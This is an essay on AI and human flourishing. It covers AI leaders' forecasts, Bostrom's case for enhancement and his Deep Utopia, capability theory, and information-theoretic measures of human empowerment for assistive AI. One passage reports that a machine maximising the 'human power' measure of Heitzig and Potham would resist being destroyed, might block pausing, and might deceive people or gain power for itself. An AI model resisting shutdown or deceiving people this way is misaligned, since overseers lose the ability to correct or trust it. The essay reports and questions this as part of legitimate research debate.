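Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants to put safety before speed. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him calling acceleration at all costs a "crazy suicide mission". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes AI that far exceeds human performance, but mostly in particular fields and with strict limits on its autonomy. He still expects expert-level medical AI within a few years and cheap, plentiful renewable energy before 2040.

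This design may conflict with Amodei's forecast. A specialised system could be enough to diagnose diseases, but Amodei's compressed century depends on AI that runs whole research programmes. Limiting that AI's independence might make it safer but slow discovery. Suleyman, who hopes for almost all the benefits without the most extreme risks, doesn't say how much speed he would give up.

The leaders also disagree about jobs. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear but, as TechRadar reports, also says that "we'll all get better stuff". Suleyman wants AI to support human roles rather than take them away. Hassabis leaves the matter open. In a post that Reece (2026) quotes, he asks what economic models would help everyone thrive once scarcity ends, and what would then give people purpose. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas have since assessed eleven possible economic policies in an essay for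 the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started.

Altman wants superintelligence to be widely distributed, according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says "intelligence and energy", the "limiters on human progress"*. Hassabis wants a new American watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Its tests would be voluntary at first and compulsory later, and the industry would help fund the watchdog. Suleyman wants companies and governments to coordinate because developers who take fewer precautions may be able to move faster.

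Séb Krier, who co-wrote *Positive Alignment*, emphasises the design of the systems themselves and wants developers to aim at flourishing directly.

### The conditions Amodei adds

*Machines of Loving Grace* assumes that people have handled the risks of AI. Amodei discusses what handling them would require in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Democracies would stop selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to the Chinese Communist Party, and would forbid their own governments to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. AI companies would also need close oversight, because ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for organisations with so much power. Governments would tax the rich more heavily, perhaps with a special tax on AI companies.

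He had become more pessimistic about work. He predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, even while the economy grew faster. In 2024 he had relied partly on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from specialising and trading even with someone who is better at everything. He now argued that if AI became thousands of times more productive than people, even the small costs of dealing with them could outweigh the gains from trade. People's wages might then be very low even if they still had something to offer.

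He thinks sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. At those rates, the economy would grow tenfold, roughly the increase behind Russell's sum, in about 13 to 24 years. Many people could be out of work well before then, so it matters a great deal who receives the gains along the way.

Amodei also said that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought democracies could at most slow it slightly, if they kept chips from their rivals. By the autumn, however, Anthropic's leadership was proposing a slowdown.

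### The record to late 2026

Amodei's five-to-ten-year period begins when powerful AI arrives, so it is too early to test his main forecast. His expectations for AI itself have been largely accurate so far. In January 2026 he reported that AI wrote nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic, although two years earlier it could barely complete a single line. The research organisation METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take people about four hours, with 50% reliability. Newer models can do much longer tasks.

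ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) records Altman's forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". The forecast proved right in mathematics, where AI has solved famous open problems. But mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Their field lacks most of the obstacles on Amodei's list, so success there is weak evidence that medicine will speed up as much.

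AI's best-known achievement in biology is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei considers it a proof of principle but notes that it is a narrow tool.

In November 2025, Suleyman reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of the difficult cases that *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges for doctors. Doctors solved about 20% at most and ordered many more expensive tests. The system is clearly good at hard written cases, but most patients have more ordinary complaints, and a correct diagnosis improves someone's health only if treatment follows. At the time, Suleyman was still looking forward to the system entering production.

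None of the sweeping cures on Amodei's list has arrived. His example of a fast approval, the COVID vaccines, predates today's AI, so it shows that regulators can move quickly but not that AI will give them more drugs of that quality. No large economy is growing by 10% a year. Amodei agreed in January 2026 that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs, and faster programming is still far from raising living standards for most people.

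### Whether abundance amounts to flourishing

Even if all the forecasts came true, Sen would ask what people were able to do with their wealth, and an Aristotelian would ask whether they were living well. Money is useful only for what it brings, and a healthy person can be lonely or bored. A wealthy, healthy world might therefore contain many people whose lives were not going well.

The best reply is that health is valuable in itself as well as a means to other things. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes both bodily health and a life of normal length, and severe illness can take away most of the others. A person with untreated schizophrenia may be unable to work, keep friends or plan a life, so a cure could restore many real freedoms at once. Escaping extreme poverty could do the same. Amodei also chose his topics by looking for the areas that could most directly improve people's lives.

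This reply works well for people who are ill or poor, but it is much weaker for those who are already healthy and comfortable, for whom "better stuff" may add as little as a tenth brand of washing powder. Discovery itself might offer them something more. In a dialogue with Manyika, Hassabis says that nothing thrills him more than finding out something for the first time. But if machines make the discoveries, fewer people may have that experience.

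Amodei accepts that comfort is not enough. In 2026 he imagined an AI system that watches everything a person does and tells her exactly what to do and say. Her life might be "good" in the sense that everything turned out well, but she would have no freedom and nothing to be proud of.

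## Enhanced minds and wider experience

For people who are already healthy and comfortable, more goods and better medicine may add little. Some philosophers think the largest gains would come from changing human beings so that they live much longer, understand more and feel things nobody can feel now. Nick Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that such changes could be very good for most people alive today. He leaves aside their cost, risks and effects on society.

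Some of these changes would probably need very advanced AI. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom describes what it would take to put a new skill directly into someone's brain. A machine would have to read the state of billions or trillions of connections between neurons, interpret what they encode, work out how to add the skill without damaging what is already there, and then physically alter the connections. He considers this a task for mature superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans.

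Bostrom focuses on three general capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as appreciating music or humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. Bostrom calls one of these capacities posthuman if it far exceeds the maximum any present human can reach without new technology. Anyone with at least one posthuman capacity is a posthuman, so a person who stayed vigorous for 300 years but was otherwise ordinary would qualify.

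A capacity in this sense does not by itself give someone a capability in Sen's sense, which is a real freedom to do or be something. A prisoner with a posthuman memory would have the capacity but few such freedoms.

### From small gains to large ones

Bostrom's argument starts from things that almost everyone wants. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People value small improvements in their health, understanding and emotional lives, and they spend heavily on medicine and education to get them.
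2. People who already have a great deal of one of these capacities usually still want more of it.
3. People who have a capacity are generally better judges of its value than people who lack it.
4. So further gains are probably valuable, at least up to the highest level that any human has reached.
5. It would be odd if gains stopped being valuable exactly where the present human range happens to end.
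6. So posthuman levels of these capacities could be very good to have.
7. People could acquire them while remaining themselves and keeping their commitments, so it could be good for people living now to become posthuman.

Bostrom argues that his conclusion is plausible but doesn't claim to prove it. The evidence for the second step is strongest for healthspan. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who spoke on the patients' behalf had expected them to trade away much more. Bostrom compares this with paraplegia. Many able-bodied people think it would make life not worth living, but most people who become paraplegic find that it doesn't.

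Younger people's opinions about long life are harder to interpret. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when asked whether reaching 100 would be worth eating carefully, exercising regularly and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress, 64% said yes. Bostrom suspects that people treat the first question as a mind game and give the answer that sounds wise. The second question may also have led them to picture a healthier old age.

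For cognition, Bostrom relies mostly on his own observation that gifted people are at least as eager to improve as everyone else. An extra $100 means little to a millionaire, but a small gain in musicality seems to matter a lot to a good musician. He admits in a footnote that the musician may have become good because she was already unusually keen. In that case, her enthusiasm is poor evidence of what musicality is worth to other people.

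The fifth step is the easiest to dispute. Height helps a basketball player throughout the present human range, but nobody would want to be five metres tall. Bostrom can answer that evolution set the present range without selecting for good lives, so there is no special reason for the value of a capacity to peak there. That reply is fair, but it doesn't establish where the peak is.

IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gives Bostrom's theoretical figure for average life expectancy with advanced AI as 1,200 to 1,400 years. Someone who never aged would have a life expectancy of 1,400 years if their risk of death stayed at 1 in 1,400, or about 0.07%, every year. Many young adults in rich countries already have a risk about that low, so the figure requires an end to ageing but not to accidents.

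### Experiences closed to present brains

A second argument, which doesn't depend on what people already want, starts from the limits of the human brain. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) points out that chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions or philosophy. Human brains presumably have limits too, so the thoughts, feelings and activities open to people are probably a tiny part of what is possible. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome such limits. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) makes the same point through a fictional letter from an enhanced person of the future, who asks present humans to be thankful for their ears as well as for music, and then to wonder "what other harmonies are there in the air". Adults may be unable to appreciate emotions that no human has had, just as a young child can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

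To suggest that some of these unknown experiences are good, Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon, and reasons that so much land is likely to contain something of enormous value.

But a larger space probably contains both better and worse things. Suppose again that the value of each option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Among n options, the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average and the worst 1/(n + 1). With two options, these are about 0.67 and 0.33, and with 99 they are 0.99 and 0.01. Someone who picks at random can expect 0.5 in either case. The size of the space is therefore a reason to explore only if explorers can tell good options from bad ones and turn back. A villager who dislikes the plains can walk home, but a person whose brain has been changed may no longer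 want to go back, because her tastes have changed too.

This makes it hard to know whether a new kind of experience is good. Bostrom borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, an experience you can't imagine could already be a value for you by your present standards. The theory explains how such values are possible but doesn't identify any. You would need a different brain to become acquainted with the experience, and the change that let you have it might also make you approve of it, much as Parfit's drug makes people want more of it every morning.

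An enhanced person's approval is better evidence if she can explain it by something she cared about before the enhancement. Someone who used to enjoy a fugue as a pleasant blur might report that she can now follow all four voices and hear how they fit together. Her old self would recognise that as a gain. Such explanations become less likely as the changes get larger, which is a reason to go slowly. Bostrom recommends careful, incremental exploration, in which people also learn from each other's experiences and from works of the imagination. "Letter from Utopia" warns that "fools will build fools' paradises" and that every emotion has a function, so people should wait to redesign their pleasures until they are wise enough to do it well.

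### Whether the enhanced person is still you

Even if being posthuman is good, becoming posthuman might not be good for you. Bostrom supposes that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs. Bloggs would still gain nothing by turning into Haydn if he lost his own memories, goals and personality in the process, because he would have been replaced by a second Haydn.

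Bostrom replies that enhancement can add to a person without erasing anything. He thinks identity is safest when the changes come gradually, the person freely and competently chooses each step, and she can still use her old capacities. She should also keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and be able to fit the change into her life story.

Very long lives are a problem even without any change to the mind. Walter Glannon argues that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not connect its beginning to its end. Simple arithmetic supports his argument if the connections fade steadily. Suppose each decade preserves 90% of whatever links a person to her present self. About 12% (0.9²⁰) would remain after 200 years, and less than one part in a million after 1,400 years.

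Bostrom answers that better memory could stop the fading and that people can have projects lasting centuries. He also argues that Glannon's reasoning would make it undesirable for a child to grow up, which nobody believes, because adults remember almost nothing of early childhood and small children make no plans for middle age. This seems right as far as survival goes, since becoming a stranger to one's former self over several centuries is hardly worse than dying at 80.

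The comparison with growing up is less convincing for large changes to thought and feeling. Unlike a baby, an adult may have a considered view of what sort of person to be and may want to keep it. Bostrom partly accepts this. He grants that if Mr Bloggs is devoted to Mrs Bloggs, and one of her deepest wishes is that he not become posthuman, then enhancement might be bad for him overall. Bostrom claims only that most people are not in that position.

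### What very large gains might cost

The philosopher Nicholas Agar would reject the fifth step of Bostrom's argument. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, he defends moderate enhancement, which leaves people within or close to the present human range, and opposes radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. The blog post *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014) explains that Agar doubts radical enhancement is good for the enhanced person, which is a separate concern from safety or fairness.

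Agar distinguishes an enhancement's value as a means from its value in itself, and running shows why the two might differ. For delivering a message 42 kilometres away, a faster runner is always better. But people who love marathons value the pacing, the fatigue and the rivalry with others who feel the same fatigue. Someone rebuilt to cover the distance in ten minutes would deliver the message sooner but might have lost most of what made running worthwhile.

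Bostrom answers that posthumans could take on harder challenges, in a society that includes others like them, and still enjoy simple things. A listener who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still enjoy folk songs. This argument is more convincing for enjoyment than for companionship. When Bostrom describes someone becoming posthuman, the person stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends and finds new friends who discuss more serious subjects. He presents this as an improvement, but the old friends might disagree, and it is in some tension with his condition that an enhanced person should keep many of her relationships.

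In *Humanity's End*, Agar argues that greatly extended lives could also lose experiences of great value. This might happen because people with more to lose would take fewer risks. A mountain climb with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death shortens the life of someone with 40 years left by an average of 0.04 years, or about two weeks. For someone with 1,400 years left, the average loss is 1.4 years. But the loss is 0.1% of remaining life for both climbers, so by that measure it is not irrational for the longer-lived one to go, though people might feel differently about it.

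A transhumanist can also try to avoid Agar's objection by reaching the same level through many moderate steps, each close to what people can do at the time. These steps would give friends and institutions time to adapt, but they would not help if what Agar values depends on staying near today's human range.

### When machines do everything better

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers what people would do with their lives if superintelligence arrived safely and they used it well. In that world, nobody would need to make an effort for any practical purpose, and people could redesign human nature itself. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between two ways people could become redundant.

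Shallow redundancy means machines do all the paid work. Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could cope with this by educating people for hobbies, friendship, sport, nature and the arts instead of jobs. This has historical precedents. Chapman (2026) adds in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* that work is meaningful only for a minority of people. He imagines the rest enjoying the company they now find at work, without the tedium, in something like an improved village.

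Deep redundancy is worse because it affects leisure as well. People do many pastimes partly for their results. They exercise to get fit, study to learn things and tend a garden partly to have flowers. In Bostrom's imagined world, people could get these results without the activities. Tiny robots could condition a person's muscles while she slept, brain editing could supply the knowledge, and a machine would grow better flowers.

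Bostrom responds with several layers of value, each based on a more demanding idea of a good life than the last. For example, a woman in this world may be thinking of learning the piano, though a machine plays better than she ever will and she could have the skill installed overnight.

Technology could give her lasting bliss without a piano. Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss this, since the drugs people associate with artificial pleasure are poor versions of what would be possible. But he distinguishes being bored from leading a boring life. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character rewires himself to love turning table legs on a lathe and happily makes more than 160,000 of them, so his life is very dull even though he is never bored.

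Her experience could therefore be richly textured as well as pleasant. With enhanced hearing and judgment, she could understand great music better than any critic today. She might eventually run out of the most interesting music, but some pleasures don't fade with repetition. Bostrom suggests that a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier.

So far she has only listened, but she might also play because she likes playing, just as people sing in the shower even though better recordings exist. A machine that plays better doesn't reduce the pleasure for someone who enjoys the activity itself.

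If someone who could have skills installed wants something to strive for, she can give herself an artificial purpose by resolving to learn a difficult sonata through practice alone. She then has to practice, because an installed skill would not meet the goal. Mountaineers do this when they climb a peak that a helicopter could reach. Bostrom made a similar suggestion to Bi about knowledge, that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later, like bottles of rare champagne.

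Social and cultural ties can give her purposes that she did not invent, which would answer a sceptic's objection that she made up the problem in order to solve it. Her brother may ask her to play at his wedding, or her grandmother may have hoped that someone in the family would keep up the old songs. A machine can't do these things for her, because her brother wants his sister to play. But if he doesn't care how she learned, she can still install the skill the night before, so her months of practice have a point only if somebody values the learning too.

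Raising a child is a harder test of this last layer, because a child benefits from good care whoever provides it. Bi asks Bostrom about a robot that is better than a human parent at changing nappies, teaching and giving emotional support. Bostrom answers that replacing the parent would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship, even if the robot looked identical to the parent and nobody noticed the change. He thinks relationships are one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive. This gives parents a reason to stay in their children's lives, but it is less clear that they should insist on doing every task themselves when the robot would do it better.

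### Doing things and having them done

The experience machine, used against hedonism in the opening discussion of well-being, also bears on these proposals. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick gives several reasons for refusing to plug in. People want to do things as well as experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank hardly is. They also want contact with a reality that other people haven't made up for them.

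Nozick then imagines two more devices. A transformation machine would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any effect you wanted in the world. He suspects that people would still be dissatisfied, because they want to live their own lives and not have machines do it for them. Brain editing is close to a transformation machine, and superintelligent AI is close to a result machine. The three devices would give the pianist the impression of playing, the skill to play and a room full of music, but none of them would involve her actually playing.

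The objection is a strong one against a life of pure pleasure. It is much weaker against enhanced cognition, since a person who hears more of what is in a fugue has more contact with reality than before, and it also doesn't defeat the case for activity pursued for its own sake.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give people's usual refusal to plug into the experience machine. Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking people to imagine learning that they had been on such a machine all along. Many chose to stay, which suggests that people refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have. A deep utopia would also remove one ordinary reason for refusing, because nobody who plugged in would be leaving practical work undone, though they might still be leaving people who loved them.

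### Meaning, sport and utopia-free zones

Some people will want their lives to make a difference. According to Hammerton, Bostrom concedes that people in a deep utopia would fail one condition in Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, which requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good, which people would have more opportunity to do than they have now. On his own theory, a life has meaning when it has a purpose that takes up much of it and reaches beyond everyday existence, and producing something valuable is only one way to have such a purpose.

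Hammerton finds this plausible but thinks Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories. Hammerton's more damaging criticism is that Bostrom suggests great beauty and pleasure might compensate for a shortage of meaning but never says how to weigh them against meaning. Without that, nobody can tell whether the pianist's life is better than that of a present-day musician who earns a living and is sometimes miserable.

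*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether activities such as sport and religious ritual would keep their value. Weightlifting results depend mainly on biology and training. If science fully understood both, a computer could predict exactly how much each athlete would lift after two years, and there would be little reason to hold the contest. Religious ritual seems safer, because nobody can send a robot to fast in their place, but it might lose its mystery if superintelligence settled which religion, if any, was true. The essay also criticizes some of Bostrom's purposes as gimmicky. In one, a person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend's climb will make a difference to somebody.

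The blogger prefers zones where utopia is suspended, an idea that Bostrom mentions only briefly. People could climb there without rescue robots, or farm knowing they would go hungry if the corn failed. They could also use an experience machine to live as Napoleon for a century, with little or no memory of the world outside. These zones would restore real stakes, but they need a rule for the climber who falls into a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind. If rescuers always come, the danger was never real, but if they don't, a society that could easily save her lets her die while she is asking for help.

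## Enlarging what people are able to do, and measuring it

Ordinary AI systems already change what people can do, and designers need a way to tell which changes are worth making. London and Heidari (2023) point out in *Beneficent Intelligence* that about half of the published guidelines on ethical AI don't mention benefiting anyone. Their model of benefit, based on Sen's and Nussbaum's work, distinguishes real help from mere convenience and from several kinds of wrongdoing.

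### What counts as a benefit

In Sen's account, a person's freedom is the set of lives she could lead, given her resources, her characteristics and the society she lives in. An AI system is one more resource, so we can always ask whether it would help her more than another resource would, such as a better bus service for an older woman who wants library books.

London and Heidari pick out two parts of the set of lives available to a person. Her real freedom consists of the lives in which she stays above a minimum level of every basic capability. They use Nussbaum's list of ten as the basic capabilities. Her best lives are those that no other available life beats by her own considered values. They don't reduce these values to a single number, so several different lives can be among the best.

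Suppose a retired painter cares about her family and her painting, and rates each life open to her on both. The first life scores 8 for family and 3 for painting, the second scores 5 and 7, and the third scores 4 and 6. The third is worse than the second on both counts, so her best lives are the first two, and it is up to her which to lead.

London and Heidari set two minimum conditions for treating her permissibly. She must keep at least one life above the basic minimums, and for each of her best lives, she must afterwards have an option that is at least as good on every count. Suppose an AI care service moves her closer to her grandchildren but leaves no room for a studio. The first life improves to 9 and 3, but the life that scored 5 and 7 disappears. A system that added the scores would record no loss, since both lives total 12. The move violates the second condition, because none of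 her remaining options scores 7 for painting.

That condition is very strict. Taken literally, it would stop a government from closing a railway line if one passenger's preferred life depended on the line. It makes more sense as a rule for a personal assistant than for policymakers, who have to weigh one person's plans against another's.

Some things that pass these tests do little good. A smart speaker that plays music without its owner reaching for a phone benefits most people only weakly. A benefit is meaningful if it improves someone's real freedom or the best lives open to her. London and Heidari's examples include a system that finds victims in collapsed buildings and one that plans meals and shopping for a person whose memory is starting to fail. The planning system might let her keep living alone, but it would also make her vulnerable, because its faults could seriously harm her once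 she relies on it for something that matters.

### How help goes wrong

London and Heidari describe five ways in which a system can fail people morally. Three of them can arise when a son installs a monitoring system in his mother's home because he worries about her safety. If she values her privacy more than safety and he overrides her, this is unjustified paternalism. If he threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts the system, it is coercion, and if he hides how much it records, it is deception. Exploitation serves somebody else's material gain, as when a social media company profits from keeping people online at the expense of their health. Domination, the broadest of the five, means having enough power over people to make them serve your goals whatever their own may be, for example by controlling which political news they see.

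Paternalism is sometimes justified. Suppose a friend who wants to go uptown is so busy talking to you that he boards a downtown train, and you pull him off. London and Heidari accept this because you know what he would choose, he has missed a fact, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off the train is a small burden compared with going the wrong way. They expect such cases to be rare, since people often misjudge one another's values. Their most convincing AI examples are restrictions that people choose for themselves, such as software that stops its owner from sending messages while drunk.

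Although the model is mathematical, London and Heidari don't intend anyone to automate it. Automating it would require knowing each person's considered values and the right minimum for each basic capability. Other researchers have looked for a formula that requires neither.

### Empowerment: influence measured in bits

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can influence what happens next. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel between an agent's actions and what the agent's sensors later detect. Engineers use channel capacity to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the person's action is the message, and the later state of the world is the output.

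In symbols, where A is the action and S the later state,

empowerment = the largest possible value of H(S) − H(S | A)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(S) is the uncertainty about what will happen, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. The difference between them depends on how often she takes each action, so the formula uses the mix of actions that makes the difference largest. We use this mix to score her situation, not to predict what she will do.

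*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person and a robot that controls four doors. The person can't fit through door A. Doors B and C lead to different rooms, and door D leads to the same room as C. If the robot opens B and C, she can enter either room or stay where she is, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well doesn't increase it. If every door is locked, her empowerment is 0, as it is whenever all of a person's actions lead to the same result.

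Unreliable results lower the score too. A lift with two buttons scores 1 bit if it always goes to the right floor. If it goes to the wrong floor a tenth of the time, the score is about 0.53 bits. If it goes to the wrong floor half the time, the buttons make no difference and the score is 0.

Russell expects a machine that knows nothing about people's preferences to take "empowering" actions. This formula gives such a machine a definite quantity to maximise, so it can expand what people are able to do without guessing what they want.

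However, channel capacity has a drawback as a measure of a person's power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that it describes what is achievable over many repeated uses. A telephone company can correct errors by spreading a message over a long code, but someone choosing a surgeon for one operation cannot correct a mistake this way.

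Empowerment also does not measure whether people can get what they want. Suppose one lever always produces outcome A and another always produces B. New levers then replace them, the first producing A or B with equal probability and the second producing C or D with equal probability. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome always shows which lever the person pulled. But with the new levers, the person cannot be sure of getting any particular outcome.

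### Human power: goals that people can reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure based on goals, where a goal is any condition of the world that a person might want, such as "the essay is finished". For each possible goal, the machine estimates the probability C that the person would reach it if she wanted to, given how people really behave, including their mistakes. Each step of delay reduces C slightly. The machine doesn't try to find out which goals she has.

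Her individual power is then

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

If she can reach any of four goals for certain, the sum is 4 and her power is 2 bits. If she can reach each of them only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power is 0 bits. The coin-toss levers fit the second case, because each of the four outcomes comes up half the time when she pulls the lever that can produce it. The original levers give her two certain goals, and so 1 bit. Human power is therefore higher with the original levers, whereas empowerment is the same for both sets.

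Squaring C rewards reliability, but it also means that a person with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals she chooses scores 0 bits, the same as someone who is sure of reaching one of the four but can't reach the others. If each goal is equally likely to be the one they want, the first person succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. Many people would prefer to be the first. Without the square, the first would score 1 bit and the second 0, but the coin-toss levers would then score as high as the reliable ones, which Heitzig and Potham want to avoid.

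The next formula combines the power of everyone affected:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 4 bits between them. If each has 2 bits, each contributes ¼ to the sum, and P = −log₂ ½ = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, the sum is 1/16 + 1, and P is about −0.09.

This only partly protects the weakest person. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, meaning each can choose between two goals and is certain to achieve either one. At ξ = 1, P is about −0.58. If one of them loses that choice while the other two rise to 3 bits each, P increases to about −0.32, so the machine would count this as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that if ξ is raised to 3, no gain to seven others who also start with 1 bit could make up for taking away one person's last choice.

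A final formula combines P over time and penalises uneven power and uncertainty about the future. The machine tends to choose high-scoring actions, but not always the highest-scoring one, because the formula probably leaves out something important about power.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this from axioms. They show, for instance, that only a sum of C raised to a power greater than 1 satisfies their requirements for individual power, up to a change of scale. They chose other parts, including the exact exponent of 2 and the simple form of C. The proofs are useful because a critic can see which axiom to reject. Under one axiom, called neutrality, a person's power depends on how many goals she can reach and how reliably, not on which goals they are.

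### How such a machine would behave

In one of Heitzig and Potham's small models, the machine decides how many options to offer someone who makes more mistakes as the menu grows. With the exponent at 2, the best number is about e^β − 1, where β measures how accurately she chooses. At β = 2, the machine would offer her about six options. She would pick the one she wants 60% of the time from a menu of six, compared with 88% from two and 13% from fifty. A machine that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible.

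The machine also sometimes checks before carrying out a command. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay lowers C by 1%. If the machine obeys at once, C is about 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, and lets her start again when her answers conflict, C rises to about 0.96. One confirmation is best in this case, because a second lowers C slightly by giving her another chance to make a mistake while confirming a correct command.

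It would also make binding promises about its conduct, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham expect it to follow social norms and divide resources fairly evenly, though their arguments for this are informal.

The machine's response to an off switch is more troubling. It usually lets people pause it, but it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because its owner would permanently lose its help. It may also block pausing if she would lose a lot of power without it. Its reason to stay on grows as it becomes more useful. Russell wanted machines that leave this decision to people. Heitzig and Potham reply that the machine resists only when resistance increases human power as they measure it, so it isn't clear that this is bad. That is reassuring only if their measure and the machine's predictions are right.

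They acknowledge other side effects. The machine might deceive people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them cooperate. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

Dependence is another difficulty. In the example of the two AI tutors, the one that writes the student's essay raises her chance of having a finished essay at least as much as the one that teaches her to write, so the teacher needn't score higher on human power. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the machine assume there is a small chance that it will break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to prepare them to manage without it.

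The machine does not have to learn what each person wants, but all these results assume that it has an accurate model of the world and of how people would pursue any goal they might have. Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper, and they warn that a poor choice of goals or an overly optimistic model of human behaviour could lead to wishful thinking.

### Assistants trained to empower people

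The experiments so far have used versions of empowerment rather than human power. Du and colleagues first simulated a person on a small grid who was trying to reach a goal while heavy blocks stood in the way. When four blocks surrounded the person, an assistant that maximised empowerment freed them in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal also always succeeded if it had only two possible goals to consider and one was right. When any space might be the goal, it succeeded half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. The empowerment assistant was slower, taking 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for goal inference with the two candidates.

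Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A software copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the site. In one version, its training included a bonus for keeping a wide range of positions within reach, a rough substitute for empowerment that is quick to calculate. Players landed 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the bonus. Players also found that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier. But when the bonus was too large, the copilot kept the player's options open by hovering, which prevented her from landing.

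Four years later, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to larger problems. It used "effective empowerment", which measures how much influence a person's actual actions have, rather than the most influence she could have. The assistant was paired with a simulated human in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the human's reward. The gains were smaller in the other two kitchens, and no real people took part.

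Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because it needs only a record of behaviour. But if someone always does the same thing, her actions carry no information and her effective empowerment is zero, whatever else she could have done. A person who fasts on principle and a person who has no food would therefore get the same score, and Sen wanted to tell these two people apart.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used the idea to train assistants that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the assistant misjudged their intentions. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that programmers have little influence over the result while typing something predictable, so their assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To prepare the training examples,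 a language model estimates how likely the text after a given point in a program is. The method then selects the longest stretch whose probability is still above a threshold, without needing anyone to rate the suggestions.

In simulations with a language model as the programmer, this training nearly tripled the success rate on average, compared with training an assistant to copy the next stretch of code. Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained model whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens, or word fragments, without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained model, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of the accepted code.

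These results are good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops at the right point, but weaker evidence for empowerment as an aim. The trained assistant's suggestions were also much shorter, which may explain some of the preference. Predictability is also a poor guide to importance, since a line that sets the dose in a medical program may be easy to predict and still deserve a person's attention. The study tested code completion in programming puzzles, whereas engineers who leave nearly all the coding to AI still have to decide what to build and whether the result is acceptable. An assistant that empowered them would have to recognise those choices.

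### When helping one person reduces another's power

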